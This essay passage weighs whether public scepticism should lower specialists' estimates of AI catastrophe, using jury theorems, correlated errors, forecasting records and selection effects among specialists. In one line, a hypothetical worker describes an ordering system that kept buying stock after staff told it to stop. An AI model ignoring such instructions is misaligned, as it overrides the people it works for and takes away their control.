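Specialists' evidence screens off the public's verdict only if it includes the public's evidence. Weatherson's *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* explicitly makes an exception for cases where someone who disagrees with you has different evidence. Their disagreement is then a sign that they know something you don't, and you should adjust your view.

The most plausible candidate is knowledge about institutions, like that of the nurse and the retired civil servant. Millions of people have watched an employer introduce new software, find that it doesn't work, and go back to the old system. Others have seen a manager ignore a fault for months because reporting it would have been embarrassing.

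But it isn't obvious whether this knowledge should raise or lower the estimate. The first experience suggests that organisations abandon things that fail, and the second suggests they don't. Poll respondents are also unlikely to have drawn on either experience when choosing from a list of threats that includes asteroids and volcanoes. A specialist who wants to use this knowledge would learn more by asking hospital staff how long a ward can run without its computers than how likely humanity is to die out.

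Lay people may also have a sense of how often predicted disasters fail to happen. But specialists can count how many past forecasts came true and see who made them and on what grounds. The public's scepticism is a reason to do this if they haven't already. Once they have done it and given the results proper weight, the scepticism is no further evidence on this point.

### Why a thousand answers can count as five

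A large number of answers might make up for the weakness of each one. The classic argument for this is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In it, a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time in a group of 101 and more than 99.9% of the time in a group of 1,001.

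If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the same arithmetic makes a majority of 1,001 almost certainly wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that people who learned they did worse than chance could reverse their answers. But nobody can learn whether their judgment about extinction is better or worse than chance, because there is no run of past extinctions to check it against.

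A vote also doesn't record how confident people are. If every voter thought AI had a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, they would all say a catastrophe isn't coming. So a unanimous "no" from 1,001 people would be compatible with an estimate as high as the specialists' median.

Independence is the most problematic condition. Jurors in the same trial hear the same witnesses and may sit in the same stuffy room, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that considering only trials with the same evidence and conditions can restore independence, but then the jurors may no longer be competent. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in a security recording, most jurors will get the verdict wrong, and adding jurors makes a wrongful conviction more likely.

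Their own version of the theorem allows for such cases. It assumes only that voters are at least as likely to face a problem on which they beat chance by a given margin as one on which they fall below chance by the same margin. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below 100%.

Lay people judging AI could easily be in the position of the jurors with the misleading recording. Many of them know AI mainly as a chatbot that drafts emails and sometimes gets things wrong. If that experience is a poor guide to far more capable systems, it misleads all of them at once. Films about murderous robots could mislead just as many people in the opposite direction.

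Even a little influence from a shared source can make a large group unreliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that when voters sometimes copy an opinion leader, a very large group is still almost certain to be right if each voter's probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is a voter's chance of being right when deciding alone. For voters who are right 60% of the time on their own, that limit is about 17%. If they copy a popular broadcaster more often than that, a large enough group will almost certainly be wrong whenever the broadcaster is wrong.

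For numerical estimates, there is a simple formula for how much dependence costs. If n people make estimates with equally large typical errors, and the average correlation between their errors is r, then averaging their estimates is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A correlation of 0 means that you can't predict one person's error from another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The formula comes from the variance of an average, the usual measure of how far the average tends to stray. Averaging n estimates divides the variance by n if their errors are independent, but if the errors are correlated, averaging can't remove the part that everyone shares.

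| People asked | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 | 5.0 |

If the correlation between people's errors, r, is 0.2, then 1,000 people count as about five independent people, and so do a million, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of adding another source can fall very quickly.

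The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. A poll can't measure the real correlation between people's errors, because that would require knowing the right answer. But it is unlikely to be tiny when so many people get their picture of AI from the same news stories, films and products. A sample of 1,000 shows what the public thinks to within about three percentage points, though its size does much less to show whether the public is right.

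As a rough calculation, suppose that one respondent's scepticism would by itself multiply a specialist's odds of catastrophe by 0.9, a generous weight for someone who has thought about the question for half a minute. A thousand independent sceptics would then reduce a credence of 10% to practically zero. If they count as only five independent sceptics, the credence falls to about 6%. Actual polls show a divided public, so the fall should be smaller.

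### Copying, checking and shared rules of thumb

An average correlation doesn't show how people came to agree, which can matter as much as the size of the correlation. Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you have taken the guru's opinion into account, his followers' opinions add no evidence, however many followers there are. A follower who adopts the guru's opinions only 80% of the time, or even 40%, can be just as uninformative. If the follower is as likely to adopt a false opinion as a true one, the likelihood ratio of the follower's agreement is 1, so it adds no evidence.

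A second person's agreement counts as evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the first person when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have reached the belief separately, like another eyewitness to a crime. Or they may have learned of it from the first person but examined the reasons, and been ready to reject them if they were bad. According to *When experts disagree* (2006), Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general, and his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption.

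Jennifer Lackey goes further and denies that an opinion is worthless just because it depends on someone else's. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains Lackey's argument with a story about a logic exam. You don't know the answer to a question, so you look at the answers of three equally able classmates. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other. You would normally side with Beth and Chad, but you saw Chad copy from Beth.

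Lackey says the value of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied Beth's answer. If he checked her working, or at least considered whether she was reliable, he was exercising his own judgment, and his agreement gives you some extra reason to trust her answer. If he copied blindly, his opinion adds nothing. Lackey's explanation is that someone who forms beliefs so carelessly is no longer an epistemic peer, so she sees no need for a separate rule against dependent opinions.

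Barnett thinks a rule is still necessary, and his counterexample involves no copying. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from the way it struts, and one woman, Dawn, tells it from the way it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn says a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. You should be about equally confident in the two answers, because you have the results of only two methods. Each of the millions is a good judge of chickens, so Lackey can't explain this by calling them careless.

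On Barnett's account, a second opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the first. This fits Lackey's examples too. Suppose Beth is right five times in six. If Chad always copies her, their agreement leaves the probability that she is right at 83%. Their agreement raises it to 91% if he checks her work and catches half her mistakes, and to 96% if he is as good as Beth and works independently.

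Unpredictable opinions can also be worthless as evidence. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die. If it lands on six, he writes the opposite of Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies her. If you already know Beth's answer, you can't be sure what Chad will write, but you learn from it only whether he rolled a six. So disagreement among people who have seen the same news report doesn't prove that they judged it independently. Some may have believed it and others dismissed it for reasons unrelated to whether it was true.

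Barnett's chicken example is more relevant to the public than the exam example. People can live in different countries, follow different news and never discuss AI, yet all reason that the world won't end now because it hasn't ended before. If a million people use that rule, their opinions count as one. But Lackey is right that some lay opinions deserve more weight than mere repetition. Someone who hears a commentator mock the idea of AI catastrophe, and then compares the commentator's claims with their own months of using AI at work, has done some checking. A poll records that person's answer the same way as the answer of someone who only repeats the joke.

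### When public fear is an echo of specialists

Americans were more worried about AI by the autumn of 2026. By the same test as before, this doesn't confirm the specialists' view if the same alarm from specialists about a danger that wasn't real would have worried the public just as much.

If specialists' warnings would alarm the public 80% of the time whether they were true or false, public alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a specialist's estimate of 10% should not change. If people are slightly better at recognising true warnings, so that false ones would alarm them only 70% of the time, the ratio is 8 to 7 and the estimate rises to about 11%. The table at the start of this section gave much larger increases, to 18% or 44%, because it treated the public's response as a new source of information, so those figures don't apply to a specialist who helped to cause that response.

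The polls of September 2026 followed public warnings from people in the industry, so at least some of the recent fear is probably a response to those warnings. Politics may affect who listens to them. If people were mainly responding to what they had seen AI do, concern would probably have risen among American conservatives as well as liberals, unless the two groups' experiences of AI had been very different.

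AI's share in the Existential Risk Observatory's American surveys had already risen by ten points before those warnings, in the eight months to August 2026. Some people may have become worried through using AI themselves, which would make their belief partly independent of the specialists'. But specialists and company leaders had been giving warnings for years by then, so the dates alone can't show whether people's worry came from their own experience or from what they had heard.

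If public alarm mostly follows heavy news coverage of warnings, public calm may mostly reflect a lack of such coverage. Few Britons picked AI in early 2022, before ChatGPT put it constantly in the news. The public would probably have answered the same way whether or not the danger was real. A critic can't consistently treat the calm of 2022 as ordinary people's independent judgment and dismiss the alarm of 2026 as a product of news coverage. Specialists are also inconsistent if they explain away the calm as ignorance but welcome the alarm as good sense.

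Specialists can also mistake repetition of their own warnings for independent agreement. Suppose a specialist gives a warning, a newspaper reports it, and a few weeks later the specialist hears the same worry from a neighbour and a senator. The specialist may feel reassured, but their agreement isn't new evidence if they are only repeating the original warning. Specialists can mislead one another in much the same way.

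Pollsters could help by asking people who have become more worried about AI what changed their minds. Someone who mentions hearing a scientist on the radio gives specialists no new evidence. But if a warehouse worker said that the ordering system had kept buying stock after staff told it to stop, specialists would have a new report worth investigating, even if the worker still thought nuclear war was the bigger threat.

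## How well the public, elites and specialists have judged risks

The more closely public opinion matches real danger, the more the public's low ranking of AI should lower specialists' estimates. Polls about AI can't measure how close that match is, but we can check people's judgments of other risks whose true size later became clear.

### Familiar causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues tested how well people could judge the frequency of 41 causes of death in the United States, from botulism to heart disease. Some participants saw two causes at a time, such as asthma and tornadoes, and said which killed more people. Others were told the true number of yearly deaths from one cause and estimated the number for each of the rest.

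Participants got the broad order right. They knew that cancer and heart disease kill far more people than measles or lightning. When they compared two causes, they were unreliable if one killed less than twice as many people as the other, and they also made some much larger mistakes. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but most participants thought tornadoes killed more. They judged accidents about as deadly as disease, which killed about 15 times as many people, and homicide about as deadly as stroke, which killed 11 times as many.

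On the whole, participants overestimated rare causes of death such as botulism and underestimated common ones such as stroke and diabetes. Any imprecise judge would make some errors of this kind, since a guess about a disease that kills two people a year can be hundreds too high but only two too low. But participants also gave higher figures for dramatic deaths than for quiet ones that were equally common, probably because dramatic deaths are easier to remember and get more news coverage. They made the same errors even when told to avoid them.

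People's estimates of the number of deaths were less reliable than their rankings of the causes. Those told that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year gave higher estimates than those told that electrocution killed 1,000, but the two groups ranked the causes in much the same order. The college graduates' estimates of extinction risk also changed between the two answer formats, by a far larger amount.

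This is a fairly good record for dangers that people have lived with. Most adults have known someone who died of cancer, and newspapers report tornado deaths. Nobody has died in an AI takeover, so people can't judge that risk by remembering cases. We can't even infer from the study whether they are likely to overestimate or underestimate it. Their estimates will be too high if they overestimate rare and dramatic deaths, but too low if they judge by what they can remember happening.

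### A new disease

COVID-19 was also outside most people's experience when it arrived. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 other British adults to make four predictions about the size of the pandemic by the end of the year. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) reports that the experts' median forecast for deaths in the United Kingdom was 30,000 and the lay median was 25,000. The true figure was about 75,000.

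For each answer, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about three quarters of the ranges would have contained it, but only 44% of the experts' ranges and 12% of the lay people's did. The figure was 16% for lay people who scored high on a numeracy test, so poor numeracy explains little of the gap.

The experts were only slightly closer on the number of deaths, but they had a much better idea of how wrong they might be. If they had given the public's forecast the same weight as their own, their estimate would have fallen to 27,500, which was further from the truth. Public opinion was a bad reason to lower an estimate in this case because both groups' forecasts were already too low. But both groups were judging the size of an outbreak that had already begun, when death counts from China and Italy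 were available, and neither had to predict in 2019 whether a pandemic was coming.

The World Economic Forum surveyed a broad group of elites in late 2019 and published the results in January 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading in Wuhan. Respondents ranked infectious diseases tenth by impact over the next ten years and did not place them among the ten most likely risks. In the following year's report, infectious diseases ranked first by impact and fourth by likelihood.

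The 2020 ranking wasn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who gave a severe pandemic a 20% chance in ten years could reasonably have thought ten other risks were more likely. The jump a year later is harder to defend. The long-run danger of pandemics had barely changed, so respondents must have raised the ranking mostly because they had just lived through one. People who study pandemics had been more worried beforehand. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group convened by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. If broad elites tend to rank a threat higher only after it has arrived, their ranking of AI as 30th over the next two years is weak evidence that AI will be safe during that time.

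### Ehrlich's famines

Specialists can also predict catastrophes that don't happen. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade, including those in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed a few million people. Meanwhile, food production grew faster than population. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972 as farmers planted new high-yielding varieties.

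Ehrlich can't claim that his warning prevented the famines, because plant breeders had developed the new wheat before the book came out. He was an expert on animal populations, especially butterflies, but the forecast also depended on how fast farmers could raise their yields, which agricultural scientists knew more about. He took population growth as given and underestimated people's ability to adapt. Critics suspect AI risk specialists of making the same mistake by expecting AI to keep improving while companies and governments don't adapt.

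The comparison with Ehrlich is limited because he presented mass starvation as a certainty, so the 1970s refuted him, whereas the absence of a catastrophe would not refute a specialist who gave it a 25% chance. People also remember Ehrlich because he was so badly wrong. Measuring how often specialists exaggerate would require a list of warnings drawn up before the outcomes were known, including those that turned out to be right or too mild. From Ehrlich and the COVID-19 forecasters alone, it isn't clear that specialists overestimate risks more often than they underestimate them.

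### Forecasts of AI progress from 2022

The most useful record on AI itself comes from the 2022 tournament on existential risks, in which superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions. The outcomes of 38 are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with them. Four of the 38 asked how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table shows how much probability each group gave to what happened.

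| Test and outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

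Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. On average, the experts assigned the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

These results can be treated as evidence about which group better understood AI progress. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the results are far from independent, because rapid progress in language models lay behind all four. If they count as only one result of average strength, the ratio is about 3 to 1, which is enough to prefer the experts on this subject but not to ignore the superforecasters.

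The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only where progress was fast. Their greater accuracy on AI could therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect a lot from the technology they study.

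Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which the Forecasting Research Institute compares to the gap between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. The people in this sample were probably better forecasters than ordinary adults, so a typical poll respondent might have done even worse.

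The professionals' record was not impressive either. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. So specialists have good reason to combine their own judgment with that of other people who are reasonably skilled.

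### A newer comparison of experts and the public

The tournament's questions date from before ChatGPT. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts about AI. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and policy researchers. Few of them are likely to be specialists in catastrophic risk, so LEAP mainly tests the AI forecasts of informed people outside that field.

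In the first three waves, the median member of the public expected less progress than the median expert in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

Most of these forecasts are for 2030 or later, but a few have already been tested in 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best figure was 1.5 hours when LEAP opened a survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, asking what it would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)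 reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast for the end of December and came within 18 minutes of the experts'. By December, the strongest models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than METR's 80%, but all three forecasts now look too low, by much more than they differed from one another.

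The groups differed much more about when AI would complete eight-hour tasks at the same 80% standard. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The public's date is hard to reconcile with its own forecast for 2026, in which task length doubles from 1.5 hours in April to 3 hours in December. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, so the public's answers imply that progress would almost stop after 2026. The experts' date implies a milder slowdown.

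AI's progress in mathematics surprised every group LEAP surveyed. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous mathematical problems. Experts put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), and the other groups gave similar answers. In November 2026, more than a year before the end of 2027, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

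Some people gave low figures because the prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. Others were wrong about what AI could do. They doubted that current methods could produce deep new ideas, and some thought AI would need entirely new designs. One expert cited a June 2025 statement by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI was still very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. The Riemann proof came 17 months later. Since experts and the public gave similar probabilities, the proof is no reason to trust one group over the other, but it does count against anyone who was confident that progress would be slow.

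Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts for two of five tests were about right and two more were fairly close. On the fifth, a test of hacking skills called Cybench, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch thinks this was partly because forecasters assumed the test would stay hard instead of extending the existing trend. These forecasts covered a much shorter period than those in the 2022 tournament, which may be why they did better.

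Some LEAP answers can't be scored in this way. For one question, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would later say each fitted best. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress, and the institute first reported this as a 23% probability. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording.

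Changes in the groups' forecasts provide some indirect evidence of how well they judge AI's effects. LEAP asked the same people in 2025 and 2026 how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts, while the public's gap widened. The right answer for 2040 isn't known yet, but a group that keeps revising its estimate in one direction in response to news probably started too far the other way.

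### Why the public expects less harm

Many people may rank AI low because they think it is less likely to cause a disaster than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the same panel for the probability that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

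The public's lower figure doesn't seem to come from a more favorable view of AI. In the previous wave, 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Many ordinary people apparently expect AI to be bad for society but not very powerful. If so, their low estimate of the risk of disaster depends partly on expecting slow progress, and that expectation has so far been inaccurate.

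This weakens the case for lowering specialists' estimates. Many lay people expected slow progress in AI, and their doubts about an AI catastrophe deserve less weight if they rest on that mistaken expectation. The doubts may still be right, since lay people may have better reasons for them.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

A specialist's good record of predicting AI progress would directly support their estimate of catastrophe only if the same skill produced both. The 2022 tournament provides little sign of that. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100, and found correlations that were all close to zero and not statistically significant. With only 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons, the test could have missed a modest connection, but its results don't show that more accurate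 forecasters gave consistently higher or lower estimates of risk.

People can also expect fast AI progress without expecting disaster. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts for AI completing eight-hour tasks, and were the group most likely to think AI would be good for the United States. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon outperform programmers may still be wrong about whether people will be able to control it.

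An AI catastrophe requires more than capable systems. Developers would have to build a system that does something dangerous, or people would have to misuse one. The system would also need enough access to the world to do great harm, and companies and governments would have to fail to stop it in time. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, to explain why he expected self-driving cars to spread slowly, with a new set of regulations in each city. Someone could have predicted every test score in the table correctly and still not know how fast hospitals, armies or power companies will hand control to AI.

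The risk estimates of LEAP's experts depend partly on how quickly AI capabilities advance. In the wave that ended in June 2026, they estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median was 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepted both figures and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk at 6%. If the events of 2026 then convinced that person that progress would be rapid, the estimate would rise to 10%.

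So evidence of faster progress can raise an estimate of catastrophe considerably, even though it doesn't show how well anyone predicts catastrophes. But the benchmark results don't show whether the right figure for a world of rapid progress is 10%, rather than 1% or 40%. LEAP's forecasters agreed in their written explanations that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

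No group has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and building one would take a very long time. Suppose one group gives extinction by 2100 a 25% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives, the first group will have given that outcome a 75% chance and the second 99%, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favour of the second. Humanity would have to survive about eleven independent threats, each with the same two forecasts, for the evidence to favour the second group by 20 to 1.

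Forecasters can build a record on the steps in between. The tournament's next set of questions will resolve in 2030, and LEAP already asks about accidents, cybercrime and government action. In the LEAP survey that closed on 10 June 2026, experts gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released the models. But it came sooner than most of the panel would probably have guessed, and specialists whose estimates assume that governments will react slowly should take it into account.

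## Self-selection and insularity among specialists

Without a track record, people who want to know how dangerous AI is often rely on most specialists being worried. According to premise 4, that agreement makes the danger look greater than it is. This could happen in four ways. Worried people may be more likely to enter the field, and to answer surveys about AI risk. People may look harder for arguments that AI is dangerous than for arguments that it isn't, and share them more widely. And specialists may agree partly because they have the same funders, friends and reading, which makes their agreement weaker evidence even if it doesn't push their estimates up.

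### Who enters the field

According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), people often define AI safety as work on catastrophic harm from future AI systems. Someone who thinks such harm is a fantasy has little reason to spend a career preventing it.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how a person might enter the field. A computer science student joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI, and follows debates in online forums. The student then decides on a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job at an AI company. People who find the ideas silly can drop out at every stage, and a later survey of specialists will miss them. Ahmed and colleagues argue that forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions hold the field together as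 a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. This doesn't show how much anyone's estimate changes as a result, and the student may have joined because the book's arguments were good.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that until quite recently most academics thought AI safety was fringe. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. People who joined the field anyway were probably unusually convinced of the risk. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, which suggests that this self-selection is weakening. Some recent recruits may simply want an interesting job.

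The 2022 tournament on existential risks gives a rough measure of how specialists and outsiders differ socially. Among participants, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts included people who study nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so the figure for those who study AI could be higher or lower. Attendance also doesn't show whether people became worried about AI before or after going to a meetup. Some people hear about AI risk there, and others go because they are already worried and want to meet people who take them seriously.

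The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A good argument about how training shapes an AI system's goals is no reason to expect a nuclear war, so some of the disagreement about AI probably comes from a general readiness to expect disaster. People with that outlook are more likely to choose a career studying disasters. They could still be right about all of these risks, and someone who expects powerful AI might reasonably think it will make biological attacks easier.

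### Who answers the surveys

Specialists often cite surveys of AI researchers as support from outside their own field. In mid-2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at two leading AI conferences. Of those who answered, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

Only about 17% of the people invited replied. If none of the others would have given such a high figure, the true share would be 8%, and if all of them would have, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but if worried researchers were just twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be about 32%. The bias could also go the other way, since some people answer a survey because its premise annoys them. The surveyors could find out by following up with a random sample of those who didn't reply until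 most of them do, and comparing their answers with the original ones.

Surveys of specialists are affected by who enters the field as well as by who answers. An early 2021 survey covered researchers working on long-term AI topics at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Of the respondents, 91% gave at least a 10% chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The questions differed, but the gap between 91% and 48% is large. Specialists may have given higher figures because they knew more, or because people with lower figures hadn't become specialists.

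### How much selection could matter

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that everyone who reads the arguments about AI catastrophe estimates its probability, and that the log-odds of their estimates (the natural logarithm of the odds) follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The curve is centred on a credence of 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99 or log-odds of about −4.6, and has a standard deviation of 1.5. About two thirds of readers then have estimates between 0.2% and 4%. Suppose also that the most worried 2% of readers become specialists and nobody else does.

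The cutoff for becoming a specialist is then an estimate of about 18%. In any normal distribution, the top 2% are on average 2.42 standard deviations above the centre, so the specialists' average log-odds are:

−4.595 + (2.42 × 1.5) = −0.96

That is a credence of about 28%, so the field would centre there even though readers as a whole centred on 1%. This could happen without anyone being dishonest or especially careless. The result is close to the 25% median in the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, but the match isn't evidence for the model, because many other inputs would give a similar figure.

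How far to correct the 28% depends on why readers disagree. A reader may be above the centre because they noticed a real reason for concern that most people missed, or because of a gloomy temperament or a misunderstanding. In the model, real reasons count as insight and everything else counts as noise. Choosing the highest estimates picks out people with a lot of both. Similarly, the students with the top marks in an exam were usually both able and lucky, and do a little worse next time. If insight accounts for half the variance in readers' log-odds, then on average half of the specialists' distance from the centre is insight, and the corrected estimate keeps only that half.

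| Share of the variance that is insight | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1% |
| One quarter | 2.4% |
| Half | 6% |
| Three quarters | 13% |
| All | 28% |

These corrections are large, but they depend on doubtful assumptions, including that a person's estimate alone determines whether they enter the field. If that were true, no specialist would give less than 18%, and the middle half of their answers would fall between about 21% and 33%. In the 2026 survey, the middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and some answers were as low as 5%, so people must also enter for other reasons or change their minds afterwards. Weaker selection would call for a smaller correction. For example, if specialists were a random sample of the most worried fifth of readers and still centred on 28%, readers as a whole would have to centre on about 4.5%. If half the variance reflected insight, the corrected estimate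 would then be 12%.

The model also assumes that specialists learn nothing after they enter the field. But they spend years studying AI systems, which could give them good reasons to raise or lower their estimates. They also spend those years among worried colleagues, and a survey can't separate the influence of their colleagues from that of their studies.

Another assumption makes the correction too small. The 6% figure accounts for what the specialists noticed but leaves out what the least worried readers noticed. In the model, the estimates of the least worried 2% centre on about 1 in 3,700, and half of their distance from the overall centre also comes from insight. Anyone who could learn both groups' reasons should end up below 6%.

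Some specialists reply that selection distorts outsiders' views too, because forecasters who became alarmed about AI may have left forecasting to work on it. This is true, but the effect is small if few people leave. In the model, removing the most worried 2% lowers the central estimate of those who remain only from 1% to 0.93%.

The share of the variation in risk estimates that reflects insight matters most and is the hardest part to measure. Estimates for AI are linked to estimates for other disasters, and participants' accuracy has no clear link to their risk estimates. Both findings suggest that much of the variation is noise, but neither gives a percentage.

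### Which arguments people make

Even a reader with no tendency to worry could reach too high an estimate if most of the available arguments came from one side. In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere, whose own estimate was about 10%, gave this as one reason for distrusting estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He said a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI was dangerous, and he knew of no community that had put the same effort into finding arguments against. He also distrusted long chains of reasoning that use vague concepts.

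A colleague of Sempere's in the forecasting group Samotsvety compared this with Christian apologetics. Many more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it, so apologists have replies ready for the common objections, and most critics have never heard the replies. A fair-minded person who ended up among the apologists would see their side winning. Having detailed replies doesn't make a view false, since defenders of evolution also built them up against creationists. But like Beckstead's creationist, the apologists would win most debates whether or not they were right. Sempere recalled that it had taken him some time to understand Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God and see why they failed.

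The colleague was also concerned about people who hear the case for AI risk, think the chance is one in a million, and move on to other work. They include neuroscientists who doubt that current methods can produce the relevant abilities and engineers who think progress is slow. They would probably give weak reasons if asked on the spot, and specialists could answer them. Their case might be much stronger if they spent years developing it, but they don't, so nobody can weigh the stronger version.

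Sempere added that newcomers' objections tend to differ from one another, so specialists can answer them one person at a time without facing them all together. He also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI. Taking people out of their normal surroundings makes them more willing to accept unusual beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true.

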